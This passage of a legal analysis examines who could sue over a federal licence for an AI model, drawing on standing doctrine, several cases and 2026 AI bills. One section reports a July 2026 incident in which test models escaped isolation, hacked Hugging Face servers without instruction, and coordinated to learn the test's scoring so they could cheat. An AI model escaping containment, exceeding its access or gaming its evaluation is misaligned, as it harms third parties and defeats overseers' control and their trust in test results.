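
Nash sees the rule against generalised grievances as the only obstacle to standing based on expected value. He treats it as a rule of judicial caution, which Congress could override. But a year after his article, in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court said the rule comes from the Constitution, so if it applies to a catastrophe that threatens everyone, Congress cannot override it.

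### Harms that everybody shares

Whether it applies depends largely on *Federal Election Commission v. Akins*, a 1998 case in which voters sued to learn about a lobbying group's donors and spending. Every other voter lacked the same information, but the Supreme Court held that an injury can be enough if it is "concrete, though widely shared". Courts reject suits over harms that are both shared and abstract, such as harm to a citizen's interest in seeing the government obey the law. Justia's *Substantial Interest* gives the example of an earlier case, in which citizens complained that members of Congress were unconstitutionally serving in the military reserves. They lost because the alleged violation affected them only as citizens.

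Even Justice Scalia's dissent in *Akins* would let people sue over a harm with many victims. In a mass accident, he wrote, one person suffers a burnt leg and another a burnt arm, and if both burn their arms "they are different arms". He thought the voters in *Akins* had all suffered the same loss. A catastrophe that killed the whole population would be like the accident, because each victim would lose her own life. So the government's argument in the collider case, that the harm was not personal because it would destroy the world, looks wrong. Judge Otake also seems to have asked too much when she wanted Hunt to show that AI would affect him differently from other residents. The Supreme Court warned in 1973 that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody could challenge the most damaging government actions.

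*Akins* does not help the resident, though, because the voters already lacked the information, so nobody had to estimate how likely they were to be harmed. Kavanaugh cited *Akins* in the tyre case and agreed that injuries in car crashes are concrete and personal, however many people suffer them, but he objected that they were not imminent.

He also considered whether the risk itself could be the injury, which would solve the problem of imminence because the risk exists now. He rejected the idea, partly because a risk is abstract and partly because everybody gets "the same dose". That leaves the resident without an injury that is both personal and imminent, since her death in a catastrophe would be personal but is not imminent, and everyone shares the present risk.

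Bradley and Young (2024) argue in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* that the Constitution sets no minimum probability for an injury, and that courts should ask who ought to decide whether a risk is large enough. They would usually look to the underlying law to define the injury. So if the licensing statute gave each resident a right not to face more than a stated level of risk from a licensed model, a licence that breached this limit might injure her straight away.

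This would partly answer the argument that shared risks should be left to the elected branches, because Congress would have decided which risks were unacceptable and the court would only be enforcing that decision. Her position would be stronger than Public Citizen's, which rested on a disputed reading of a law about warning lights. But under *TransUnion*, a breach of the statute would not by itself make her injury concrete. Bradley and Young think some courts read *TransUnion* too broadly, but Congress could not safely assume that the Supreme Court would agree.

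### What a published estimate of AI risk would prove

Suppose the resident files a survey in which the median AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5%. That is 10,000 times the cancer risk in the methyl bromide case, and a judge who believed it could hardly call it insubstantial. But the survey would satisfy only half of Kavanaugh's test, because it concerns AI in general and the resident also has to show how much Commerce's decision on Model M adds to the risk. If Model M accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total, her added risk is 1 in 200,000, the same as in the methyl bromide case. If a rival is about to release an equivalent model, her added risk might be close to zero.

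The government would also attack the survey's method. Public Citizen's statistician had data on tyre failures, and the court still rejected his calculations. Researchers' opinions about an event that has never happened would be easier to attack. Hunt's complaint shows that general warnings achieve little, even when they come from the defendant's own leaders. Otake noted that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carries some risks, but dismissed the case.

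A narrower estimate from the government would help the resident much more. In the methyl bromide case, the agency's figure was worse for its own side than the industry's. Suppose Commerce's review found that Model M would raise the yearly chance of a deliberately caused pandemic from 1% to 1.1%, and that such a pandemic would kill one American in a hundred. The resident's extra risk of death would be 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is twice the lifetime cancer risk that counted as an injury in 2006, and Commerce could not easily dismiss its own calculation as speculation.

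Her best chance would be to sue in Washington, D.C., where she could still cite the methyl bromide ruling. Even there she might lose, because a court that reads "substantial" very strictly could decide that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is too small.

### *Duke Power*: suing over a smaller harm

Plaintiffs may find it easier to get a court to consider a catastrophe if they sue over a different injury. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two nuclear plants under construction in the Carolinas challenged a federal law that capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. They argued that the cap would deny victims fair compensation. No accident had occurred, and a serious one was very unlikely.

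The Supreme Court let them sue without deciding whether the risk of an accident was enough for standing. It relied on harms that the plants would cause in normal operation, including small releases of radiation and the heating of two lakes that people used for recreation. The trial judge had found that the company probably would not finish the plants without the cap, so a ruling against the law would probably prevent those harms. Once the neighbours had standing, they could argue about compensation for accidents, even though that argument was unrelated to the harms that gave them standing. The Court rejected the argument and upheld the cap. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not with the Court's view of standing, thought the "string of contingencies" behind the suit was "too delicate".

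The data centre's neighbour might similarly use the noise or pollution next door to get a court to consider whether Commerce ignored the risk of extinction. She would have to show that the centre would be quieter or cleaner without Model M. Unlike the neighbours in *Duke Power*, who claimed that the cap was unconstitutional, she would be suing under the APA, so her interest must also arguably fall within the licensing statute's zone of interests.

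In the wildfire case, the D.C. Circuit held that the same injury must satisfy both constitutional standing and the zone-of-interests test. The neighbour therefore could not rely on noise for the first and extinction for the second. If the statute protected people only from dangerous AI capabilities, the noise would fall outside it, and extinction would not be imminent enough for standing. The dentist with the security bill is better placed because her injury is a present cost and preventing cyberattacks is one of the most likely reasons for Congress to license AI models.

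## Viasat v. FCC: rivals, neighbours and firms already harmed

Part of a challenge to SpaceX's satellites also failed because no single injury satisfied both tests. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had licensed SpaceX to provide internet service from a large constellation of satellites, and in 2021 it let the company fly about half of them at a lower altitude than first planned. Two competitors, DISH and Viasat, and an environmental organisation, The Balance Group, challenged that decision in court. All three lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), but only DISH got a ruling on whether the FCC had been right.

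DISH sells satellite television and feared that SpaceX's signals would interfere with its own. The judges did not question its right to complain about this, since the communications statute directs the FCC to prevent interference. DISH lost because its experts had measured interference by their own method, while SpaceX's plan passed the test in the FCC's regulations, and an agency does not act arbitrarily by following its own rules. If Commerce wrote its safety tests for AI models into a regulation, a challenger with a better test might likewise have to attack the regulation instead of Model M's licence.

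The court also refused to consider two of DISH's arguments because the communications statute requires that arguments be raised with the FCC first, and nobody had raised these. A similar clause in an AI statute would disadvantage outsiders, who might not learn of a confidential review until it had ended.

Viasat and The Balance Group claimed instead that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the FCC to prepare an environmental assessment before approving the change.

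### The debris, the costs and the members

Viasat had one satellite near SpaceX's constellation. It feared that a SpaceX satellite would hit something else and that the debris would then hit Viasat's satellite. It did not seriously argue that a SpaceX satellite would hit its own directly.

The FCC had estimated the chance of the first collision at between 1 in 44 and 1 in 200 over the next century. That collision would have to produce fragments large enough to do damage, and Viasat itself said that only 0.5% of the debris now in orbit is that large. One of those fragments would have to travel towards Viasat's satellite, go undetected and hit it despite the usual procedures for avoiding collisions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, called the theory "much too speculative".

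Even 1 in 200 is a thousand times the cancer risk that gave the Natural Resources Defense Council standing in 2006. But the cancer figure was the risk to each person, while the FCC's figure was the chance that some SpaceX satellite would hit something. Viasat's affidavit did not show how likely its own satellite was to be damaged. A company would make the same mistake if it told a court that Model M had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a serious cyberattack somewhere, without giving evidence about its own servers.

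Viasat also said that SpaceX's satellites made its own launches more complicated and expensive, and that the FCC had licensed a competitor. The court did not doubt that a crowded orbit might cost Viasat money, but purely financial losses fall outside NEPA's zone of interests because the statute protects the environment.

Viasat replied that "orbital crowding" was itself an environmental harm, like traffic. The argument had some basis, because courts have let people use NEPA to contest congestion near their property, including a Manhattan apartment owner who objected to a jail across the street. Katsas answered that such a plaintiff has to be close to the congestion, and Viasat had no people in orbit.

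The Balance Group's concerns fitted NEPA better, but it could not show an injury. It said it had diverted staff and spent at least $10,000 on activities related to SpaceX, but did not explain how it had used the money. Under the 2024 mifepristone ruling, even an itemised account of spending on research and opposition would not be enough.

Two people filed statements as members of the group, but neither described what membership involved. The D.C. Circuit asks whether members fund an organisation, guide its work or choose its leaders. Reading its emails or following its Facebook page does not count. The AI safety association could fail this test if it has donors and newsletter readers but no real members. The dentist should be able to say that she pays dues and votes for the board.

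An environmental group can get further than this. In a case about a later SpaceX licence, the D.C. Circuit (2024) considered the International Dark-Sky Association's claim that the FCC had skipped a required environmental review, but upheld the licence.

### Banks, travel agents and a casino

The zone-of-interests test comes from a dispute about banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, had ruled that they could sell data processing to other banks and to their customers. Companies already in that business sued, and the lower courts dismissed the case for lack of standing. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, Inc. v. Camp* (1970). It held that the economic harm from new competition met the constitutional requirement for standing, and that the companies' interest was arguably one that the banking statute protected.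 *"Standing" and Remedial Rights in Administrative Law* (Nelson, 2019) traces modern doctrine on suits against agencies to this decision.

The statute limited bank service corporations to providing bank services. It gave data processing companies no rights, but confining banks to banking also spares other businesses from competing with them. Later in 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court revived a suit by 42 Massachusetts travel agents in *Arnold Tours, Inc. v. Camp*. The agents had used the same provision to challenge a ruling that let banks offer travel services, and the First Circuit had dismissed their case.

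The test has since helped neighbours as well as competitors. David Patchak lived near land in rural Michigan that the Interior Secretary had agreed to acquire for a Native American tribe, which planned to open a casino. He expected the casino to increase traffic and crime, lower property values and end the area's rural character. He argued that the law let the Secretary acquire land only for tribes that were under federal jurisdiction in 1934, and that this tribe was not.

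The government said Patchak's interests had nothing to do with the statute, because he was worried about how the land would be used and the statute concerned who would own it. The statute authorises the Secretary to acquire land "for the purpose of providing land for Indians".

Justice Kagan rejected this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Match-E-Be-Nash-She-Wish Band of Pottawatomi Indians v. Patchak* (2012). A plaintiff need not show that Congress meant to benefit people like him, and he gets the benefit of any doubt because the test includes the word "arguably". The Secretary's regulations also required her to consider how a tribe would use the land and whether that use might conflict with others nearby, so neighbours were "reasonable—indeed, predictable—challengers" of her decisions.

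The courts never decided whether Patchak was right about the tribe, because in 2014 Congress ordered them to dismiss lawsuits over the land. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2018. Congress could do the same to a successful challenger of Model M.

Kagan's reliance on the regulations matters for AI because an agency can bring more people within the zone of interests by choosing to consider more factors. If Commerce's rules required it to examine the data centres where a model would run, the neighbour could argue that her interests were part of the decision, even if the statute was about dangerous capabilities.

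### Would a rival's lost sales count?

A rival developer should have little trouble showing injury in fact. Under the doctrine of competitor standing, courts accept that when an agency lifts restrictions on a company's competitors, the added competition will almost certainly harm the company.

The D.C. Circuit's *Air Excursions LLC v. Yellen* (2023) illustrates a limit on competitors' standing to sue. The Treasury paid $30 million in pandemic relief to a bankrupt Alaskan airline. Another company, FLOAT, had bought much of the airline for $8 million, including its rights to federal money. Air Excursions, which planned to fly the same routes, argued that the payments were unlawful and helped FLOAT undercut its fares.

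The court held that a windfall for a competitor is not the same as more competition. FLOAT might have spent the money on anything, and Air Excursions' own complaint alleged that FLOAT's owners had used some of it to reduce their stake in the company. Air Excursions also gave no figures for FLOAT's fares. The link to increased competition would have been obvious if the Treasury had reimbursed FLOAT for selling discounted tickets.

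The Sixth Circuit applied the same limit in *Mackinac Center for Public Policy v. United States Department of Education* (2026). The Mackinac Center, a Michigan non-profit, can offer staff the prospect of student loan forgiveness after ten years in public service. It argued that pausing loan payments for everyone weakened this advantage over private employers. It lost because it did not identify the employers it was competing with or allege that the pause had stopped it from recruiting or keeping a single employee.

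Model M's licence would put a new product on the market, not just give its developer a windfall. A rival that sells a similar model to the same customers is a direct competitor, so its injury should be enough. The result might differ if the rival challenged a federal grant that paid for the developer's chips.

The rival would find it harder to show that its lost sales fall within the zone of interests of a law written for public safety. It could compare itself to the data processing companies and travel agents, whom Congress had not set out to help either. But the banking statute in those cases kept banks out of other companies' markets, while an AI safety law would keep out dangerous models, whoever made them. The rival could also cite the e-cigarette retailers in *R. J. Reynolds*, but they wanted to sell the product that the FDA had refused to authorise.

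A 1988 D.C. Circuit ruling also counts against a suit by a rival. Firms that sold advanced treatment for hazardous waste argued that federal rules on other ways of handling it were too lenient. Stricter rules would have brought them more customers and perhaps protected the public too. The court held that their commercial interest fell outside the zone of interests protected by a law about health and the environment, because it matched the law's aims only by chance. It worried that such firms would press for whatever rules sold their services, even if those rules made no one safer.

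A rival that relied only on lost sales would therefore probably lose in Washington, unless Congress had shown some concern for fair competition, for example by requiring Commerce to hold every developer to the same safety standard. A rival that had paid for months of testing could then object that the department had let Model M's developer skip it. Congress has good reason to care about this, since careful developers may cut corners if careless ones reach the market first.

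The rival can also sue as a possible victim. If Model M can break into the rival's servers, the rival can claim the cost of defending them, as the dentist does. A commercial motive, such as wanting to sell more of its own models, does not disqualify a plaintiff who also has an injury of the kind the statute covers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A break-in in July 2026 shows what the third challenger, a company already harmed by an earlier model, would have to prove. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models then, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the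 test.

Between 11 and 13 July, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 copies of the models had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

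Hugging Face plainly suffered a concrete injury. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reports that it rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Those are ordinary business costs, and the intrusion resembles trespass, which courts have recognised for centuries. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face would easily have standing to sue OpenAI for its losses.

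Harm from an earlier model may not be enough to let a firm challenge the licence of a later one, because of *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police in Los Angeles stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light in 1976. He said an officer put him in a chokehold without provocation until he passed out, damaging his larynx. He sued for damages and for an order restricting the use of chokeholds. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he could seek damages but not the order, because having been choked once did not show that the police would probably stop him again and choke him without reason.

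Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that nobody can prove in advance that the police will choke them, so nobody could ever challenge the policy. The objection is serious, but *Lyons* remains the law. Because the APA offers no damages, a suit under it is also entirely about the future. The harmed company must therefore show that Model M is likely to injure it, whatever an earlier model did.

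If the earlier break-in had happened as the one at Hugging Face did, the government would point out several differences. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that lacked the safeguards of its public products. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws that let the agents in, and OpenAI has tightened its controls.

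The attack also took place during testing. If the statute required a licence only for release, the developer could still test Model M internally after a court cancelled its licence. The company would be in a better position if Congress had also required approval for risky testing.

Even so, Hugging Face has better evidence of a future threat than Lyons had. The police had no particular reason to stop Lyons again, but agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material they could use, and later models may well do the same. In May, OpenAI agents on an unrelated task had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials without permission. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

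One of the models involved in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model OpenAI had launched publicly that week. It played a smaller part, but copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. That weakens any claim that only unreleased prototypes behave this way.

To connect this history to Model M, the harmed company would want results from the developer's or Commerce's tests showing that Model M also escapes its restrictions and attacks outside systems. It could then rely on the cost of extra defences, as the alfalfa farmers did.

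### The data centre next door

The neighbour's injury is already happening. She can hear the data centre's cooling fans, and if the centre burns gas for its electricity, she may be breathing the exhaust. Her problem is traceability, because many things besides Model M's licence keep the centre running.

In practice, opponents of AI data centres tend to avoid this problem by targeting the equipment. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, gave notice that it would sue Elon Musk's company xAI for allegedly running gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without permits required under the Clean Air Act. The people living nearby did not need to show which AI model the turbines were powering, because a court order shutting the turbines down would improve their air whatever xAI did with its models.

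The neighbour who challenges Model M's licence has to prove a longer chain of causation. She must show that the licence lets the developer release the model, that customers use it, that the developer runs more chips to serve them, and that it runs those chips next door to her. Even if the court cancelled the licence, the developer could use the same building for another model or rent it to someone else, and it very likely would while computing power is scarce.

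The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar chain of causation in *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996). Environmentalists wanted the government to study the effects of a tax credit for a fuel additive made from ethanol. They argued that the credit would increase demand for ethanol, that farmers would grow more corn to supply it, and that some would do so beside wildlife areas the plaintiffs visited. The court thought it too uncertain that the credit would change what farmers did near those particular places.

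The neighbour would need something more specific, such as a statement by the developer that it was building the centre to run Model M and would not finish it otherwise. The neighbours in *Duke Power* could rely on a comparable finding about the nuclear plants near them.

The data centre's neighbour might sue under NEPA, as Viasat did. NEPA covers harms such as noise and dirty air, and she lives beside their source, so she would not have Viasat's difficulty with the zone-of-interests test. NEPA can also apply when an agency licenses a private project, but approving a model probably would not require Commerce to study the data centre.

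In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study an environmental effect that it has no power to prevent. The agency was writing safety rules for Mexican trucks and had no authority to keep them out, so it did not have to consider the pollution from letting them in. If Congress allowed Commerce to refuse a licence only when a model had dangerous capabilities, the department could not refuse one because of turbine exhaust, and so would not have to study the exhaust. Commerce could also cite *Seven County* (2025), under which agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

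The neighbour's claim would be much stronger if the licence covered the data centre as well as the model, perhaps because Congress wanted Commerce to approve the site's security. Even then, NEPA would require Commerce only to study the environmental effects, not to avoid them. The department could measure the noise, publish its findings and grant the same licence again.

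## NRC v. Texas and the 2026 AI bills: how statutes decide who may sue

So far the six challengers have mostly relied on the APA's general right to sue. Congress can replace that right with a narrower one in the licensing statute. A plaintiff whose injury is sufficient for standing may then lose because she did not join the agency's proceeding before it decided, which is how Texas lost a case about nuclear waste.

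### The nuclear waste licence

In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store up to 5,000 tonnes of spent reactor fuel in west Texas for 40 years. Texas, which had passed a law against such storage days earlier, strongly opposed the license. Fasken Land and Minerals, which owned oil and gas land in the region, also objected.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the commission must hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and must admit that person as a party. The Hobbs Act lets a "party aggrieved" by the final order petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Texas had sent comments on the draft environmental study but never asked to join the licensing proceeding. Fasken did ask, but the commission refused because Fasken's objections did not meet its procedural rules, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal.

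Both opponents also sued in the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled the licence in 2023, ruling that the commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that only the applicant and successful intervenors are parties to a licensing proceeding. Submitting comments did not make Texas a party, just as filing a friend-of-the-court brief does not make someone a litigant.

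The Fifth Circuit had relied on an exception for agencies that act beyond their powers, but the Supreme Court kept that exception very narrow. A plaintiff must show that the agency broke a specific prohibition and that there was no other way to get into court. Texas and Fasken had another way, because each could ask to join the proceeding and appeal if the commission refused. Kavanaugh compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

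Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have cancelled the licence. He thought both opponents had taken part in the proceeding and so were parties in the ordinary sense. He also argued that an agency should not be able to use its own admission rules to control who can sue it.

His objection matters for AI because Commerce would probably write the rules on who could join a review of Model M. The majority answered that a court can review a refusal to admit someone. But an outsider who wins that appeal gets only a place in the proceeding, perhaps a year after the model went on sale. She also has to know that a proceeding is under way. The nuclear commission announces licence applications publicly, but a confidential model review might be over before anyone outside the developer and the department heard of it.

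### Rivals, retailers and viewers

Two days after *NRC v. Texas*, the Court held in *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* that the e-cigarette retailers could sue even though they had played no part in the manufacturer's application. The statute allowed a challenge by "any person adversely affected". Justice Barrett contrasted those words with another provision of the tobacco law, which lets only the holder of an authorisation challenge its withdrawal and so shows that Congress knew how to limit who may sue.

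The retailers also affected where the case was heard. R. J. Reynolds is based in North Carolina, but by suing with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade group, it reached the Fifth Circuit, which had been friendlier to e-cigarette companies. The FDA argued that each plaintiff had to qualify separately to sue there, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question.

The tobacco provision covers appeals against refusals. An older communications statute also let outsiders appeal against the grant of a licence, as in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). A newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to open a radio station. Sanders Brothers, which ran a station just across the Mississippi River, argued that there was not enough advertising to support both stations. The FCC licensed the newspaper anyway.

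The Supreme Court held that a rival's lost revenue was not in itself a reason to refuse a licence, and Sanders Brothers lost its appeal. But the Court held that the company was entitled to appeal, because the statute let anyone "whose interests are adversely affected" do so when the commission granted or refused an application. The Court suggested that Congress might have thought a rival facing financial loss was the only person with enough reason to bring the commission's legal errors to court.

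In *United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the D.C. Circuit opened licensing proceedings to members of the public. For years, people had complained that WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, promoted segregation and kept Black people off the air. According to one complaint, the station had cut off a network programme on race relations while the NAACP's general counsel was appearing, and blamed cable trouble. The church and two local Black leaders asked to oppose the renewal of WLBT's licence. The FCC refused to admit them because they had suffered neither financial loss nor electrical interference. It then renewed the licence for a year without a hearing.

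Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, ordered a hearing and held that the FCC had to let responsible representatives of the audience take part. The FCC had said it would protect viewers' interests itself, but Burger thought experience had shown that this was not enough. After the hearing, the FCC renewed WLBT's licence again. In 1969 the same court overturned that renewal, largely because of how badly the FCC had treated the station's opponents, and WLBT eventually lost its licence.

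The AI safety association would like to be treated as the church was, but the WLBT case is a better precedent for joining the department's review than for getting the Dayton resident into court. WLBT's viewers already had a station that was failing them, so they did not have to predict an injury, and the case came long before *Lujan*.

### What the AI bills would let outsiders challenge

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what the department must decide, which affects whether an outsider would have anything to challenge.

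The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A challenge to such an approval would closely resemble the case of Model M. The outsider would be challenging a formal decision, so *Heckler v. Chaney* should not bar her suit.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If he merely chose not to block it, the government would cite *Chaney* and argue that no court can review a decision not to act against a company. An outsider who sued would answer that binding standards give a judge something to enforce. Her case would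 be stronger if the department had to certify in writing that a model met the standards.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, promises "strong government oversight and due process". Due process usually means protection for the company the government is regulating, so the phrase gives outsiders little reassurance. The SAFE AI Act would help some outsiders by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue the developer for its losses without overturning an agency's approval of the model.

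The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, it contains no binding federal safety standards, so a judge would have less to measure the department's decisions against.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That weakens one of the state's arguments against Model M, that a federal licence would stop it from enforcing its own AI law. The state might not need to sue, though, if it could use that law to keep Model M out.

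If Congress passed one of these proposals without a clause on who may challenge an approval, the APA would apply. An outsider could sue in an ordinary federal district court, often the one where she lives, and would normally have six years from her injury to file. She would not need to have joined the department's review. She could therefore be better off with no clause than with one like that in *NRC v. Texas*, though the developer would cite *Block* if the statute gave applicants their own route to court.

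### July's FRONTIER Act

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, shows how one clause can help developers but leave outsiders unsure whether they may sue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require approval before release. A catastrophe is, broadly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

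The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. If he made a full written finding, he could follow it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which he could renew on a fresh finding. The bill sets out these routes for contesting his decisions:

| Decision | Who may be heard by the department | Review in court |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | The developer, if it applies within 10 days; the Secretary must decide within another 30 | None before a final order, except for constitutional claims |
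| Final order or renewal | No further hearing | Federal district court in Washington, with no deadline for filing; 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit |
| Refusal to lift an order | The developer, which gets an answer within 14 days | No separate provision; probably the same court |
| Lifting an order | Nobody | No separate provision |

Only the developer gets a hearing. The provision on court review does not restrict who may sue over a final order, whereas a later provision gives "a frontier developer" a right to sue officials who try to restrict a model by some other route. Under Barrett's reasoning in the e-cigarette case, this difference suggests that people other than the developer could use the APA to challenge a final order. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which said its business depended on Claude Fable 5, would be an obvious plaintiff.

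That does not help someone who wants more restrictions. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so *Chaney* would be an obstacle for a resident who sued because he had not issued one. The closest thing to an approval is a decision to lift an order, which the Secretary would have to explain in a published document, with redactions. The bill requires him to lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so an outsider could argue that he had lifted it too soon. But he could avoid that argument by letting the order expire after 90 days, because the outsider would then have no decision to challenge.

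The bill would also create a difficulty for the dentist, because a law about catastrophes does not obviously protect her from a break-in at one practice. The government could argue that her security costs fall outside its zone of interests. Her case would be stronger with evidence that Model M could attack thousands of small businesses in one incident, causing more than $1 billion in total damage.

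An outsider might instead challenge an auditor's licence. Commerce could license an auditor only if it found the auditor independent of the AI industry and its plan for testing models adequate. Those requirements give a court a clear standard, but the plaintiff would have to show that a poor auditor led to a dangerous model, and that the model threatened her.

States would get more information and enforcement power than other outsiders. An attorney general who signed up could receive the auditors' reports, and could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day if it failed to publish a redacted version. The attorney general could also ask the department to reconsider redactions that seemed excessive. The bill exempts the auditors' reports to Commerce from FOIA, so the safety association would mostly have to rely on the redacted versions.

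### A narrow clause and a broad one

Suppose Congress is finishing the statute under which Commerce will license Model M, and has to choose between two clauses on court review. The narrow one follows the nuclear model:

> A party aggrieved by the grant or refusal of a licence may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The parties are the applicant and any person the Secretary admits because the model directly affects their interests. No other court may review the decision.

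The broad one has more in common with the tobacco law:

> Any person adversely affected by the grant or refusal of a licence, whatever the kind of harm, may petition the D.C. Circuit within 180 days after the Secretary publishes the decision. The person need not have taken part in the Secretary's review.

The six challengers would probably fare as follows.

| Challenger | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
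|---|---|---|
| Resident | Not admitted | May file, but fails on injury in fact |
| Safety association | Admitted through the dentist, if it hears of the application in time | Can sue through the dentist |
| Company harmed by an earlier model | Admitted if Model M threatens it too | Can sue if Model M threatens it too |
| Rival developer | Not admitted if it claims only lost sales | Can sue over lost sales |
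| Data centre's neighbour | Not admitted unless the licence covers the building | May file, but probably fails on traceability |
| State | Admitted if its own systems are at risk | Can sue if another attack is likely |

Nuclear licensing suggests how Commerce might decide whom to admit. The NRC follows the courts' standing rules, and for reactors it generally presumes that people living within 50 miles are close enough to have an interest. Software has no obvious equivalent of that distance. Commerce could presume that anyone who runs a program Model M has broken into is affected. That would admit the dentist, but she couldn't know she qualified until Commerce disclosed the test results.

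The rival's chances under the narrow clause look poor because of *Envirocare v. NRC* (1999). Envirocare, a radioactive waste disposal company, complained that the commission had let a competitor into the business without holding it to the same standards. The commission refused to admit Envirocare as a party because the Atomic Energy Act was not meant to protect its profits, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The judges deferred to the commission's reading of the law, which courts no longer do, so a rival might have a better chance today.

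The broad clause helps this rival most. The rival can already show an injury, and the words "whatever the kind of harm" remove its main obstacle, the zone-of-interests test. The clause also helps the association, the harmed company and the state, because they no longer have to notice an application and join the review in time. But it does not strengthen the weak causal link between Model M's licence and the noise next door.

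Even the broad clause is worse for outsiders than having no clause in one respect. A firm that Model M first harms a year after the model's release would have missed the 180-day limit, whereas under the APA it would have six years from that harm to sue. Congress could deal with this by letting people ask Commerce to withdraw a licence because of new evidence, and appeal if it refused.

### Why no clause can drop injury in fact

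The resident loses under both clauses. Congress can waive the zone-of-interests test, extend deadlines and let people who never joined the review sue, because those limits come from statutes or from how courts read them. But the injury-in-fact requirement comes from Article III, and after *Lujan* a clause that lets "any person" sue does not remove it. Adding "including any person who fears a catastrophe" to the broad clause would not remove it either.

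Congress could still let her take part before the department decides, because Article III limits courts and not agencies, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out in *Envirocare*. A statute could entitle any member of the public to submit evidence about Model M, see a summary of the tests and get a written answer to their objections before the decision. She would still need an injury to challenge that answer in court.

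A bounty might get her into court, but not to challenge the approval. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that a private person may sue over fraud against the government, because Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. Congress could likewise offer the resident a share of any penalty a developer owed for lying in its licence application. That would let her sue the developer for money, but it would not give her a stake in whether Commerce's approval stands.

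### Should outsiders be able to sue at all?

Supporters of outside suits worry that the department will come to see things as developers do, because its officials would deal constantly with a few companies and rarely with the people who bear the risks. Those companies also try to influence the law. In October *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

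WLBT is the best example for supporters of outside review. The FCC assured the station's viewers that it would protect them, then renewed the licence twice before a court stopped it. Secrecy strengthens the case for outside review of AI. Anyone could watch WLBT and judge its programmes. But if the developer supplied most of the tests for Model M and the department kept them confidential, few outsiders could tell whether the review was any good, though a judge could at least read the sealed material.

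Opponents can reply that a lawsuit is a poor way to fix a weak regulator. A court that finds the department's explanation inadequate will often ask only for a better one, and preparing for the case can take staff away from testing models. If the problem is that the department relies on developers' tests, Congress could pay for more government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that requiring models to pass a federal check before release is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones.

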